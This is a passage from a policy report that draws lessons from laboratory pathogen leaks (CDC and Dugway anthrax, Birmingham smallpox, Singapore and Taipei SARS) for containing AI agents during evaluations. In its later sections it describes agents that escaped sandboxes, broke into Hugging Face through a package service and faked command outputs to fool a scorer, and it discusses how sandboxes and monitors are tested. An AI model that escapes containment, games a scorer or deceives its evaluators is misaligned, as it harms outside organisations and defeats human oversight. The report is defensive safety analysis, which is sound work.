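The evidence against the treated virus is indirect. All four infected workers had used the general laboratory, and staff had used the virus there on dates that fit when the four fell ill. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004) noted that neither of the two researchers who fell ill that spring was known to have worked with live virus. However, one of the February cases had been inside the BSL-3 laboratory and could have caught the virus there. WHO's later statement, reproduced in Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* (2004), calls the untested virus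 the most likely cause but does not fully exclude others. WHO also recommended that laboratories adopt a new inactivation method only after rigorous testing.

### CDC: growth on the eighth day

In June 2014, staff at a CDC laboratory that helps prepare for bioterrorism wanted to know whether a faster way of identifying bacteria would work for anthrax. The instrument identifies bacteria by their proteins, so they needed extracts rather than live bacteria. They made the extracts with formic acid and a solvent, following a procedure another CDC laboratory had used on brucellosis bacteria. CDC (2014) later explained that, unlike brucellosis bacteria, anthrax bacteria form spores, which can survive chemicals that kill ordinary cells.

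The other laboratory also checked its extract, by spreading a little on a growth plate after ten minutes of treatment and waiting 48 hours to see whether anything grew. The scientist preparing the anthrax came away from a phone call thinking that 24 hours was enough. Nothing had grown by then, so the scientist moved the extracts to BSL-2 laboratories.

CDC discovered the error by luck. The scientist had meant to sterilise the plates and throw them away after 24 hours, but had trouble opening the steriliser door and put them back in the incubator. A week later, a colleague took them out and found anthrax growing on one.

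Even the full 48 hours might not have been enough. The chemicals had damaged the surviving bacteria, and some of the chemicals had passed onto the plate with the extract, where they could have slowed growth. The treatment may therefore have made it harder to detect the bacteria it had failed to kill.

According to *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, up to 70 staff may have been exposed. None fell ill. The risk was probably very small, because the extracts that left BSL-3 had spent 24 hours in the chemicals, while the sample on the plate had spent only ten minutes. When CDC later put 50,000 spores through the 24-hour treatment, only four colonies grew.

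The same laboratory had made a similar mistake in 2006, when it shipped vials of anthrax DNA that turned out to contain live bacteria. It then added checks for DNA samples and required the chief scientist's signature before shipping them. The 2014 samples were protein extracts, and nobody applied those checks to them.

### Dugway: 86 lots certified dead

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, produced dead anthrax spores in bulk for other laboratories, which used them to develop products such as detectors and diagnostic tests. Its staff killed the spores with gamma radiation, at a dose that had worked before, and then tried to grow part of each sample. If anything grew, they irradiated and tested the sample again until nothing did. Between 2004 and 2015, Dugway produced 86 lots this way and issued a "death certificate" for each.

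In May 2015, a private company developing a detector tested its sample and found live spores. BuzzFeed reported that, according to a Pentagon official, the company ran the test only because its package had come without a certificate. If that is right, the certificates had been discouraging other customers from checking.

Dugway still had 33 of the 86 lots. It retested them with a new CDC method, and 17 contained live spores. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) found that samples from those 17 lots had gone to 194 laboratories, in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. GAO counted 575 shipments. The other 53 lots were gone, so nobody can know how many of them contained live spores.

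Hassell (2015), speaking for the Defense Department, told Congress in *Opening Statement* that 31 people had started preventive treatment and that there were no known infections. He credited secure packaging and the low concentration of live spores, which were in liquid rather than an inhalable powder.

The department's own review blamed the test more than the radiation. *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*, from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, summarises the review's findings. Dugway tested only 5% of each sample, the smallest share among the four military laboratories that did this work. It also tested soon after irradiation, when injured spores may not yet have begun to grow.

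Testing 5% of a sample can easily miss a small number of live spores. If a sample contains ten live spores spread at random, the tested portion has a 40% chance of including at least one. The sample would need 59 live spores for that chance to reach 95%. These figures assume that every live spore in the tested portion grows, but injured ones may not.

Repeating the process until the sample passed gave a contaminated sample more chances to pass by luck. And if the usual dose left survivors in one sample, it had probably left some in others that passed. GAO found that repeated failures at Dugway never led anyone to review the procedure.

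Investigators disagreed about how much the staff were to blame. The department's July review, as quoted in Inside Defense, found that staff seemed to have followed their own protocols. The Army's investigation in December found that they had not always followed the rules, and that some had manipulated or carelessly produced the documents supporting the certificates. It also considered whether damaged spores had repaired themselves in storage, in which case some of the original results might have been right at the time.

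Self-repair probably doesn't explain everything. According to Hassell's figures, the other three military laboratories had 63 old lots left to test, and none of those lots contained live anthrax. Dugway worked with larger quantities, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that Dugway's procedures made a difference.

### How laboratories test their barriers

A clean result from a test for survivors can mean that the pathogen is dead or that the test was too weak to find it. Laboratories can avoid this ambiguity when they test a physical barrier, because they can challenge it with something harmless. To test an air filter, for example, a technician releases a fine oil mist on one side and scans the other side with a detector. The technician knows how much mist there is, so a clean reading is good evidence that the filter works. Technicians can also release smoke at the opening of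 a safety cabinet to check that air is flowing inwards.

The main American biosafety manual requires this kind of verification, which engineers call commissioning, before a BSL-3 laboratory opens. They also test what happens when something breaks, for instance by switching off an exhaust fan and checking that air doesn't flow back into the corridor.

The laboratory must repeat its tests every year and after any significant change. Filters wear out, seals dry, and building work can disturb the airflow. A safety cabinet needs a new certificate whenever someone moves it, because the move could loosen a filter. Between tests, a gauge at the entrance shows which way the air flows. BSL-4 laboratories also have alarms on their ventilation, and staff inspect the essential containment and life-support systems each day before work starts.

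These tests can only find failures in the parts of the system they cover. Perfect filters at CDC would not have kept the anthrax in the lab in June 2014, because a scientist carried it out. At Dugway, the Army found that inspectors read the written procedures and checked the building's condition but never reviewed how staff produced the spores.

A check can also cover the wrong item. In December 2014, CDC scientists accidentally swapped samples of live and inactivated Ebola virus, and the live samples went from a BSL-4 laboratory to one with weaker precautions. AI testers could make a similar mistake, for example by checking Inspect's default configuration and then running the evaluation with their own. They have to check the environment that the agent will use.

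### What to check before each run

AI testers have it easier than the staff at Dugway in one way, because they can try every known way out of a sandbox and still use it for the evaluation. Experts told GAO that proving a sample completely dead might require testing all of it, which would leave nothing for research.

The table below draws on developers' new practices and the failures of 2026.

| What the tester checks | Result needed to pass | Fault it could reveal |
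|---|---|---|
| The configuration of the running environment | It matches the approved one | Someone has overridden a safe default |
| Outside connections, from each container and from each tool that runs outside one | All fail except the connection to the model | An open network |
| Shared services, such as package stores and caches | They cannot fetch live material or pass files between runs | An indirect route to the internet or to other agents |
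| Passwords and keys within the agent's reach | None works outside the test | A forgotten key to a real account |
| Names and addresses of fictional targets | None belongs to a real organisation | A target that matches a real company |
| Each task, using a known solution | The solution produces the flag | A broken or impossible task |
| The monitor and stop switch, using a harmless forbidden action | A person gets the alert and the run ends | An alarm that is disconnected or that nobody receives |

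The connection attempts and the alarm test work much like the oil mist. The tester does something harmless that the barrier should stop or the monitor should detect, then checks whether it did. Without such a test, the tester can't tell whether a silent monitor means that nothing has gone wrong or that the monitor is broken. OpenAI is adding automated probes to test its controls regularly, along with decoys that raise an alarm when an agent interacts with them.

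A yearly check would be much too infrequent for AI tests, because testers can rebuild an environment several times a day. Anthropic now expects partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. The outside world changes too. Irregular points out that someone may register a domain that matches a fictional company after the scenario's designers have checked the name, so it plans to review names continuously.

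A repaired environment needs to be checked as carefully as a new one. OpenAI rebuilt its package service to fix a flaw, but agents got out through the rebuilt version. A useful check would have had to look for other flaws as well as the one OpenAI had just fixed.

Checking that each task can be solved also helps with containment, because agents that get stuck often look for other ways to finish, as they did in the ExploitGym runs. Anthropic now asks partners to make this check. The simplest proof is a working solution, but testers may not have one for the hardest tasks. For those, they could let the agent stop without penalty, which worked in Anthropic's replay.

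A task can also become impossible during the run, as happened in two of Anthropic's incidents. Both tasks might well have passed a check at the start, so testers need to keep checking that the target is reachable and pause the run if it isn't.

### Asking the model to find the way out

A checklist covers only the escape routes someone has thought of. To find others, Anthropic recommends asking the model to examine its own sandbox before the evaluation. The model first studies the configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Because this test is itself dangerous, people supervise it closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox.

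A model that finds no way out may not have looked hard enough. A probe with 20 agents could easily miss a flaw that one agent in a thousand would find. Anthropic recommends probing at length before an evaluation begins, because some evaluations involve hundreds or thousands of runs. The model might also find a flaw and fail to report it.

A tester could measure the quality of the search by planting a known weakness in the inner sandbox. If the model doesn't report it, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none. The staff at CDC could have done something similar by adding a few live spores to a treated extract and checking whether they grew on the plate. That might have shown that the chemicals were suppressing growth, or that 24 hours was too short.

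Testers could also try a new environment with a less dangerous model before introducing the one they want to test. CDC criticised its laboratory for using disease-causing anthrax in a pilot study when a harmless strain would have done. In an AI test, a model with its safeguards on could help find broken tasks and open connections. It might miss subtle flaws or refuse to look for them, so the stronger model would still have to probe the sandbox later.

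Sandboxes can have flaws even when the developer controls the whole set-up. Anthropic searched recent records of its internal evaluations and found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox. OpenAI plans to move towards continuous testing, in which its own models look for weaknesses in software, shared services and configurations.

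### What a count of clean runs can show

Testers could instead judge isolation by its record, but this takes a very large number of runs. The six break-ins that Anthropic found in 141,006 runs work out at about 4.3 per 100,000. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one break-in would be:

- 2% in 500 runs
- 35% in 10,000 runs
- 99% in 100,000 runs

A single run has a chance of about 0.999957 of being clean, so the chance that all 10,000 runs are clean is 0.999957^10,000, or about 0.65. That leaves a chance of about 0.35 of at least one break-in. A pilot of a few hundred runs would therefore probably find nothing, even if the full evaluation was likely to cause harm.

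To show with 95% confidence that the isolation fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If the failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a series that long would have a 5% chance of containing no failures. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean runs. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs.

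Short runs are also weaker evidence than long ones. The incidents in Irregular's environment usually came late in a run, so a tester who stopped every trial after 50 turns would repeat CDC's mistake of reading the plates too early.

### Why the configuration tells more

All these figures assume that runs are independent, but runs in the same environment share its faults. Four of Anthropic's six runs, for example, went wrong because of the same badly chosen name. Counting the three incidents instead of the six runs would lower the chance of trouble in 10,000 runs from 35% to 19%.

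Neither figure is a good forecast for a particular evaluation. The risk of this kind of escape is close to zero if the network is properly closed, but it could be far above the average if the network is open and the target shares its name with a real company. The message board linked OpenAI's runs even more closely.

Suppose a tester completes 30,000 clean runs, divided equally among 30 environments. If the main danger is a misconfigured environment, the tester has examined only 30 cases. Even if all 30 environments were known to be sound, the tester could conclude only that fewer than about 10% of environments built the same way are faulty.

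Clean runs don't even establish that those 30 environments are sound, because most agents do no harm with an open connection. If one run in 10,000 leads to a break-in when the network is open, a thousand runs in an open environment would all be clean about 90% of the time. A tester who initially put the chance that the network was open at 50% should still put it at 47.5% after a thousand clean runs. Trying each known route to the internet from inside the sandbox would settle most of that doubt within minutes. Anthropic likewise concluded that carefully checking every internet access path before the evaluations would have helped reveal its problem sooner.

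Inspection is much less useful against unknown flaws. OpenAI had deliberately connected its package service to the internet, and a review might have questioned that decision. But comparing the service's settings with the approved ones would not have revealed the flaws in its software. Finding those flaws requires probing the software, and the tester still needs a second barrier in case the probing misses one. Clean runs are also some evidence that the isolation holds, though mainly against models no more capable than those tested.

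GAO describes a university laboratory that had relied too much on its past success. Its staff had killed bacteria with heat "thousands of times" without finding a survivor, so they didn't have to test samples before taking them out of containment. Then a heating block failed to reach the right temperature, and live bacteria left containment. The block's temperature that day would have been better evidence of whether the bacteria were dead than all the earlier successes.

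## Who should inspect, and who must be told?

Anthropic or Irregular could have found the open network within minutes, but neither looked because both believed it was closed. Outside inspectors are there partly to catch mistaken beliefs like this, but they sometimes miss them. Two sets of inspectors visited a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham before the virus infected Janet Parker in 1978.

### Birmingham: approved after half a day

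After smallpox escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and two people died, the British government set up the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group. Its experts advised the health department on which laboratories could safely hold the worst pathogens. The group's inspector spent half a day at the University of Birmingham's medical school in February 1976. Shooter (1980) later reconstructed the visit for the government in *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*.

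The laboratory had no airlock, shower or changing room, all of which the safety code called for. The inspector recommended approval anyway, mainly because Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, was known for great care and would personally supervise the few named people who handled the virus. The inspector measured the airflow in the safety cabinet but otherwise relied on Bedson's word. Nobody was working in the smallpox room during the visit, although the laboratory's daybook recorded a lot of work that day.

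The approval required Bedson to seek fresh clearance if the staff or the work changed significantly. Both soon changed. Bedson became a professor and had little time for the laboratory, so a PhD student not on the list of named people took over the experiments. She told Shooter that Bedson had never supervised her work with live smallpox. In May 1978 the laboratory took in 22 more strains. Nobody told the panel about any of this, and the panel did not inspect the laboratory again.

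WHO's inspectors came that same month and were much less impressed. They had "considerable reservations" about the laboratory, which did not meet WHO's standards. WHO was about to declare smallpox eradicated and wanted fewer laboratories to keep the virus, and it had already agreed with Bedson that his work would end in December. Bedson accepted some of the inspectors' recommendations, disputed others, and replied that the risks "must be minimal". On August 1, WHO wrote that he should upgrade the laboratory or stop the work as soon as possible. He was on holiday and read the letter at about the time doctors diagnosed Parker.

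The agreed closing date probably made the laboratory more dangerous. It gave Bedson and WHO a reason not to spend money on the building, and it made the staff hurry to finish the new strains.

Neither WHO nor Bedson told the British government or the university what WHO's inspectors had found. WHO could advise him to stop, but the bodies that could have made him stop did not know there was a problem.

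Bedson also held several of the posts that should have been a check on him. He belonged to the national panel, chaired the university's committee on pathogens, and had been on the team that inspected his department in 1975. After Parker's diagnosis he joined the first committee that looked for the source of her infection. There were few smallpox experts to choose from. Shooter's investigation had a similar weakness, since four of its six members came from the panel whose decision they were judging, although they still concluded that the panel had been wrong.

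### The people upstairs

Parker worked in a different department, one floor above the laboratory. Shooter's team released harmless tracers in the smallpox room and found that they could drift into the outer laboratory when the door was open. From there, they rose through a service duct into a small room upstairs where Parker used the telephone several times a day. On July 25 she made an unusually large number of orders, and on that day and the day before, staff had handled the strain that infected her. Shooter considered the duct the most probable route because it would explain why only Parker caught the virus. A colleague who visited both places might instead have carried it to her on hands or clothing.

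The Health and Safety Executive prosecuted the university, whose witnesses disputed Shooter's account. The magistrates dismissed the case without publishing their reasons. Some smallpox researchers doubted that laboratory work could put enough virus into the air to infect anyone through a duct. Forty years later, a close observer suggested that Parker had probably gone into one of the laboratory's rooms herself, though nobody had offered evidence of this at the time.

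The fix would be different for each explanation, such as sealing the duct, enforcing hand-washing or locking the door. A recent vaccination would probably have protected Parker whichever explanation is right. The university had decided in 1973 to offer vaccination throughout the medical school, but the policy lapsed, and Parker was last vaccinated in 1966.

Staff on the laboratory's floor also carried a card warning their doctors that they worked near dangerous organisms. Parker had no such card. One of her doctors mistook her rash for a drug reaction, and she was not diagnosed until thirteen days after her first symptoms. Her mother caught smallpox but recovered, and more than 300 people went into quarantine.

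Companies whose systems an AI test might reach are in a similar position. Hugging Face detected the intruders but could not tell whose agents they were. Developers could give large online services a list of the network addresses their tests use and a phone number that somebody always answers. The list wouldn't identify an agent that had taken over a stranger's machine, as OpenAI's agents did on Modal, but it would have helped with traffic that came directly from a tester's systems.

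### Sverdlovsk: tracing a leak without the laboratory's help

Soviet officials blamed the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk in 1979 on contaminated meat. In 1988, Soviet doctors presented this account in the United States, with figures for 96 patients, most of whom had supposedly eaten the bacteria. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) recall in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that those of them who heard the presentations found the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

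The investigators were able to visit the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they reconstructed the outbreak from pathologists' notes, gravestones, interviews with relatives and survivors, and a list of the dead that the Russian government used to compensate families. They then mapped where each of 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April.

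Fifty-seven of the 66 had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from a military microbiology facility called Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away, and bad meat could hardly have produced this pattern.

Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended military classes inside it that began on Monday, April 2, which helped to date the release. Records from the nearby airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day. It did not blow that way again before the first known illness two days later, and it seldom did for the rest of April. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax spores had escaped from Compound 19 on April 2. They estimated that the spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram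 in total.

They documented 66 deaths and thought their list might be nearly complete, so Manheim and Lewis's figure of more than 100 may be too high. They could not explain why nobody under 24 had fallen ill. They also could not determine from outside the facility what it had been doing or what had gone wrong. The explanation that workers failed to replace a filter comes from a PBS Frontline interview with Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official of the Soviet weapons programme. According to PBS, Western inspectors had still not been allowed into the facility.

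Alibekov also said that staff soon noticed the mistake. If so, a warning could have saved many lives. Patients most often fell ill nine or ten days after exposure, and one who died fell ill only after 43 days. About 7,000 people lived in the area of highest exposure, and doctors could have given them all antibiotics. Officials gave antibiotics to patients' households and began a large vaccination campaign in mid-April. But they also burned meat at checkpoints and shot stray dogs, because the public explanation was wrong.

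Outsiders can likewise learn a lot about an AI escape from its traces, as Hugging Face did from its own logs. But only OpenAI's records could show which model had acted and why. Outsiders also can't investigate an escape they don't know about, and the two victims that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing.

### When the regulator is also a customer

When the leak at Pirbright happened in 2007, Defra licensed and inspected the site, but it was also responsible for controlling animal disease and was a major customer for the Institute for Animal Health's research. Suspending the institute's licence because of the drains would have interrupted work that Defra was paying for and relied on.

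Nobody has shown that this made Defra more lenient, but it let the argument over the old pipes go on for four years without forcing a decision. After the outbreak, Sir Bill Callaghan, a former head of Britain's Health and Safety Commission, reviewed the rules for the government. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, which had no stake in the research, regulate animal and human pathogens under a single system. The government agreed, and the executive took over the inspections in 2008.

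Irregular has a more obvious conflict of interest, because the developers whose models it tests are its customers. A firm that reports its customer's sandbox as unsafe may lose the next contract, and it has even less reason to report that its own sandbox is unsafe. Government institutes don't depend on developers for money, but AISI has relied on their consent for access to unreleased models. An institute that publicly criticised a developer might have more trouble getting access to its next model.

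The person who checks isolation should therefore not depend on the developer or the evaluator for future work. Funding inspectors through a levy on all developers and having a public body assign them would remove much of the pressure. Inspectors would still have the friendships and shared careers that are common in a small field, and these mattered a great deal in Birmingham.

### The power to close a laboratory

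The American rules for select agents give inspectors powers that WHO lacked in Birmingham. A laboratory must register before holding a listed pathogen, and registration lasts at most three years. Inspectors from CDC or the Department of Agriculture can arrive without notice, examine any site where regulated work takes place, and copy records. The programme can suspend or revoke a registration and refer violations for fines or criminal investigation.

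In July 2019, CDC used these powers to order the Army's main laboratory for research on dangerous infections, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to stop its work with select agents. A flood the year before had damaged the steam plant that sterilised the laboratory's waste water, and the Army had switched to a chemical system. CDC found that the new system did not meet its standards, that staff did not consistently follow safety procedures, and that some lacked the required refresher training.

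This is a rare case of an inspector closing a major laboratory before any known infection or escape. But the laboratory resumed only some of its work in November and did not regain its full registration until the following March. The public did not learn of the suspension until August. CDC withheld details, citing national security, and most of the early information came from the laboratory itself.

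The programme also has conflicts of interest. The Government Accountability Office pointed out in 2017 that both CDC and the Department of Agriculture run laboratories that the programme regulates. To reduce this problem, the department leads inspections of CDC's laboratories. Legal powers don't guarantee a good inspection either. The inspectors who missed the problem at Dugway had the right to examine how staff killed the anthrax.

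### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues' study of the Hugging Face attack is the closest AI testing has come to an outside inquiry after an escape. It was voluntary. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research under contract to METR, took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI.

OpenAI set the dates the study could cover, from June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. OpenAI suggested one of these, about whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' conduct. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. It cut some details of how it had trained and used the main model, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. In return, the investigators could state at the front of the text whether they thought anything important was missing. They stated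 that nothing was, except where the text noted it.

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI supplied about 285 run records, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample would miss agents that had used the message board without joining the attack. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them 1,196 records, selected by a simple search for any run that mentioned the board.

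The investigators then checked whether the new set was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. This convinced them that they had records from the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. OpenAI also benefited, because an outsider could now vouch for the evidence. Shooter recommended something similar after Birmingham, where the inspector would have learned more from the daybook than from the empty room.

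The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's view that investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Wijk and colleagues had most of the records and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so they could not run it or replay the attack with small changes, as Anthropic and AISI did with theirs. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour.

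The study also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. It therefore explains a lot about what the agents did but does not examine why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the June alert or resume in July. The public has only OpenAI's account of those decisions. Shooter, by contrast, spent half of his report on the decisions of the university, the government and WHO. He had a minister's commission, and the university gave him access to its committee minutes.

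Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Not taking a fee protects investigators from one kind of influence, but they still depend on developers for future invitations.

### Inspectors can leak too

Most of the known escapes in 2026 came from tests run by or with outside evaluators, and even AISI had one. Letting more outsiders run dangerous tests could therefore cause more escapes unless somebody also inspects the evaluators.

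Outside access can also endanger the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence research institute RUSI, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It identifies seven security risks, including theft of the model, stolen passwords, accidental exposure, and access that stays open after the work ends. Developers restrict access because of such risks, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. The risks are real, although Google, which has an interest in how much access developers must give, supported the project. The proposed remedies are mostly standard security practice, such as giving each evaluator only the access the task requires and ending it on a fixed date.

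That principle helps the case for inspecting isolation. Measuring what a model can do may require access to it without safeguards, and sometimes to its internal workings. An inspector checking the sandbox needs the configuration, the logs and permission to try some harmless connections, and could do most of this before the model is connected. The main exception is using a capable model to probe for unknown flaws, which the developer could do while the inspector watches.

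Inspectors would still learn where a developer's defences are weak, and that information is valuable to an attacker. They would need to be vetted and to store their notes securely, and a second body would have to inspect any sandboxes they ran themselves.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it. California and New York have passed narrower laws.

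| Law | Start | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code's deadlines | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to property and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
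| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", mostly those involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Incidents similar to California's | 72 hours | A new office within the state's financial regulator |

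None of these laws was written mainly for escapes from tests. The EU's Act excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The code expects developers to evaluate models before release, but this duty applies to models intended for the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Read literally, the rules might require a report of the attack only because of the 5% of agents that ran on a public model.

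California's law covers unreleased models because it defines models by the computing power used to train them. But most of its categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and none of the 2026 escapes is known to have caused any of these. One category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law makes an exception for evaluations designed to provoke such deception.

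The Hugging Face attack might fall into that category. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of the agents whose records they read had faked the output of some of their own commands. The faked outputs they examined were small tests of a method for fooling the scorer, and there was no sign that they were meant to fool OpenAI's staff. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the attack counts. The break-ins in Irregular's environment involved much less deception of the developer and probably would not count.

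The laws also do little to bring in inspectors. Under the EU's code, developers should have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer searches and can't find anyone suitable. The AI Office can demand access to a model to evaluate it. California only requires large developers to publish the extent to which they used outside evaluators. None of the three provides for routine inspection of the sandbox before a dangerous test.

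None of them is designed to warn the victim either. Ordinary data-breach laws usually require the company that was broken into to report the breach, which is little use if that company hasn't noticed. A better rule for tests would require the tester, on learning of a breakout, to tell the affected organisation immediately and a regulator within a few days, whether or not anyone was hurt. It should cover unreleased models and outside evaluators, and could also cover near-misses, such as a sandbox left open for a month, with a longer deadline. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report the May and June breakouts before the July attack, and a regulator might have asked why the package service was still connected to the internet.

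### The case against compulsory inspection

Inspection takes time and money. Evaluators already work to tight deadlines, and waiting a week for an inspector would either delay a model's release or shorten the testing. But basic checks can be automated, and an inspector could approve a standard environment once and then make surprise visits. Only the most dangerous tests would need an inspector present beforehand. A quick visit that ends in an unearned certificate may be worse than no visit, since at Birmingham an approval reassured the university for two years.

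Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. An inspector who visits every developer would learn many things that each wants to hide from the others, and a government inspector might pass them to intelligence agencies. Developers outside the country could refuse to take part. The inspection reports would also be partly secret, as at Fort Detrick, so the public would have to trust the regulator without seeing its reasons. Publishing the date, scope and result of each inspection would reveal few secrets and at least show whether inspections were happening.

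Few people understand both sandboxes and advanced models, and most of them work for developers or evaluators. In Birmingham, a similar shortage of experts led to an inspector who deferred to a famous colleague and a scientist who helped to supervise himself. AI has the advantage that much of the checking is ordinary network security, which many people outside the field can do. Shooter's other remedies, a detailed checklist and interviews with the staff who do the work, also make an inspection depend less on the inspector's reputation.

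The strongest objection to compulsion is that it could discourage disclosure. Anthropic searched its old records voluntarily, and OpenAI voluntarily let outsiders in. Lawyers might advise against both if the results could lead to a prosecution. After Birmingham, legal proceedings delayed publication of Shooter's report for about nineteen months, whereas Wijk and colleagues published theirs about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

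Voluntary disclosure has limits too, because the public hears only from developers that choose to look for escapes, and only as much as they choose to publish. A regulator could encourage reporting by promising not to fine developers for escapes they report promptly, and by punishing concealment heavily. Victims could still sue, so some lawyers would still advise silence. But a developer would risk a worse penalty from the regulator by staying silent than by reporting, provided the regulator had the right to read the developer's logs and so had some chance of finding out.

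## What should be required of the people who run the tests?

On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff traced a security alert to agents misusing the package service, and advised that the test did not have to stop. Two weeks later, agents in the same kind of test broke into Hugging Face. An inspector might have objected, but inspectors visit only occasionally and alerts can come at any hour, so most of the time safety depends on the people doing the work.

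Laboratories have rules about how much training their staff need, whether they may work alone, and whom they must tell when something goes wrong. In Singapore and Taipei in 2003, and at the CDC in 2014, such rules were missing or someone in a hurry bypassed them.

### Singapore: the wrong virus in the tube

In August 2003, a doctoral student at the National University of Singapore wanted to compare two strains of West Nile virus. One strain required a BSL-3 laboratory, which his university did not have, so he arranged to use one at the Environmental Health Institute. The institute was also growing the SARS virus in that laboratory. The student had never worked at BSL-3. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, which Demaneuf wrote for a group that investigates the origins of COVID-19, says the student's training lasted 20 minutes. *Webcast Script* (2004), a CDC broadcast, says it lasted "only a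 few minutes".

On the student's second visit, a technician prepared the West Nile virus and went to a staff meeting. The student spent about 20 minutes alone, moving the liquid into storage tubes inside a safety cabinet. Three days later he had a fever. The tubes turned out to contain SARS virus as well.

The government's review panel never found out how the SARS virus got into the liquid or exactly how it reached the student. Della-Porta, Chew and colleagues (2003), in *Biosafety and SARS Incident in Singapore September 2003*, could not establish whether live SARS virus was in the room that day, because the laboratory kept no daily record of its work. The laboratory's manual had three pages on the BSL-3 room, including a one-page floor plan.

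The laboratory's rules required masks only for work with SARS. The student thought he was handling West Nile virus, so he could have followed the rules without wearing a mask. More training would have helped him handle the tubes, but he still would not have known what was in them.

The student saw a family doctor, a hospital emergency room and a practitioner of Chinese medicine before the hospital admitted him on September 3. His tests for SARS came back positive on September 8, thirteen days after he fell ill. WHO praised the hospital for detecting the case rapidly. That seems fair, but the institute had no system for following up workers' health. Such a system might have raised the possibility of SARS a week earlier. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, count 84 people he had exposed, none of whom caught the disease.

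*The Scientific Response to a Pandemic* (2006) blames the SARS infections of 2003 and 2004 on poor training in laboratories that had the best equipment. But in Singapore the equipment was also poor. The BSL-3 room had no air-pressure gauges and no freezer cold enough for the virus, so staff carried live samples to a freezer in the BSL-2 area.

### Taipei: a shortcut before a flight

Four months later, a scientist at a BSL-4 military laboratory in Taipei found a torn waste bag leaking inside a sealed cabinet. He was an experienced researcher with a doctorate in pathology. He was working alone and had to fly to Singapore the next day to speak about his SARS research.

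Cleaning the cabinet the approved way, with hydrogen peroxide vapour, took several hours. According to Demaneuf, who relies partly on press reports, the scientist instead opened the cabinet, put his head inside, sprayed the spill with alcohol and wiped it up ten minutes later. He wore an ordinary mask and surgical gloves but no gown. AP reported at the time that he probably thought the virus in the bag was already dead. Investigators found traces of the virus on the spray bottle's handle and a light switch.

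He felt ill in Singapore and developed a fever after flying home. He told a clinic at his institution that he had flu, then stayed at home for six days while his father brought him food. His father said that his son had suspected SARS early on but feared disgracing his laboratory and his country. He went to hospital on December 16 after his father pleaded with him. His managers could not explain why nobody had checked on a SARS researcher who was off work with a respiratory illness.

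WHO's investigators found that staff worked shifts of 12 to 14 hours and that the laboratory had no procedure for reporting incidents. It also had no record that the scientist was there on the day of the spill, because he had lost his access card and borrowed someone else's. Officials quarantined between 74 and 95 of his contacts, depending on the source, and none fell ill.

One of the Taiwanese investigators asked the public not to blame the scientist, given his workload. Taiwan's science council nonetheless barred him from applying for research funding. He had broken a serious rule, so some penalty was defensible. But he had stayed at home because he feared disgrace, and the penalty gave other scientists another reason to stay at home if they developed a fever.

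### CDC: a warning that took six weeks to reach the top

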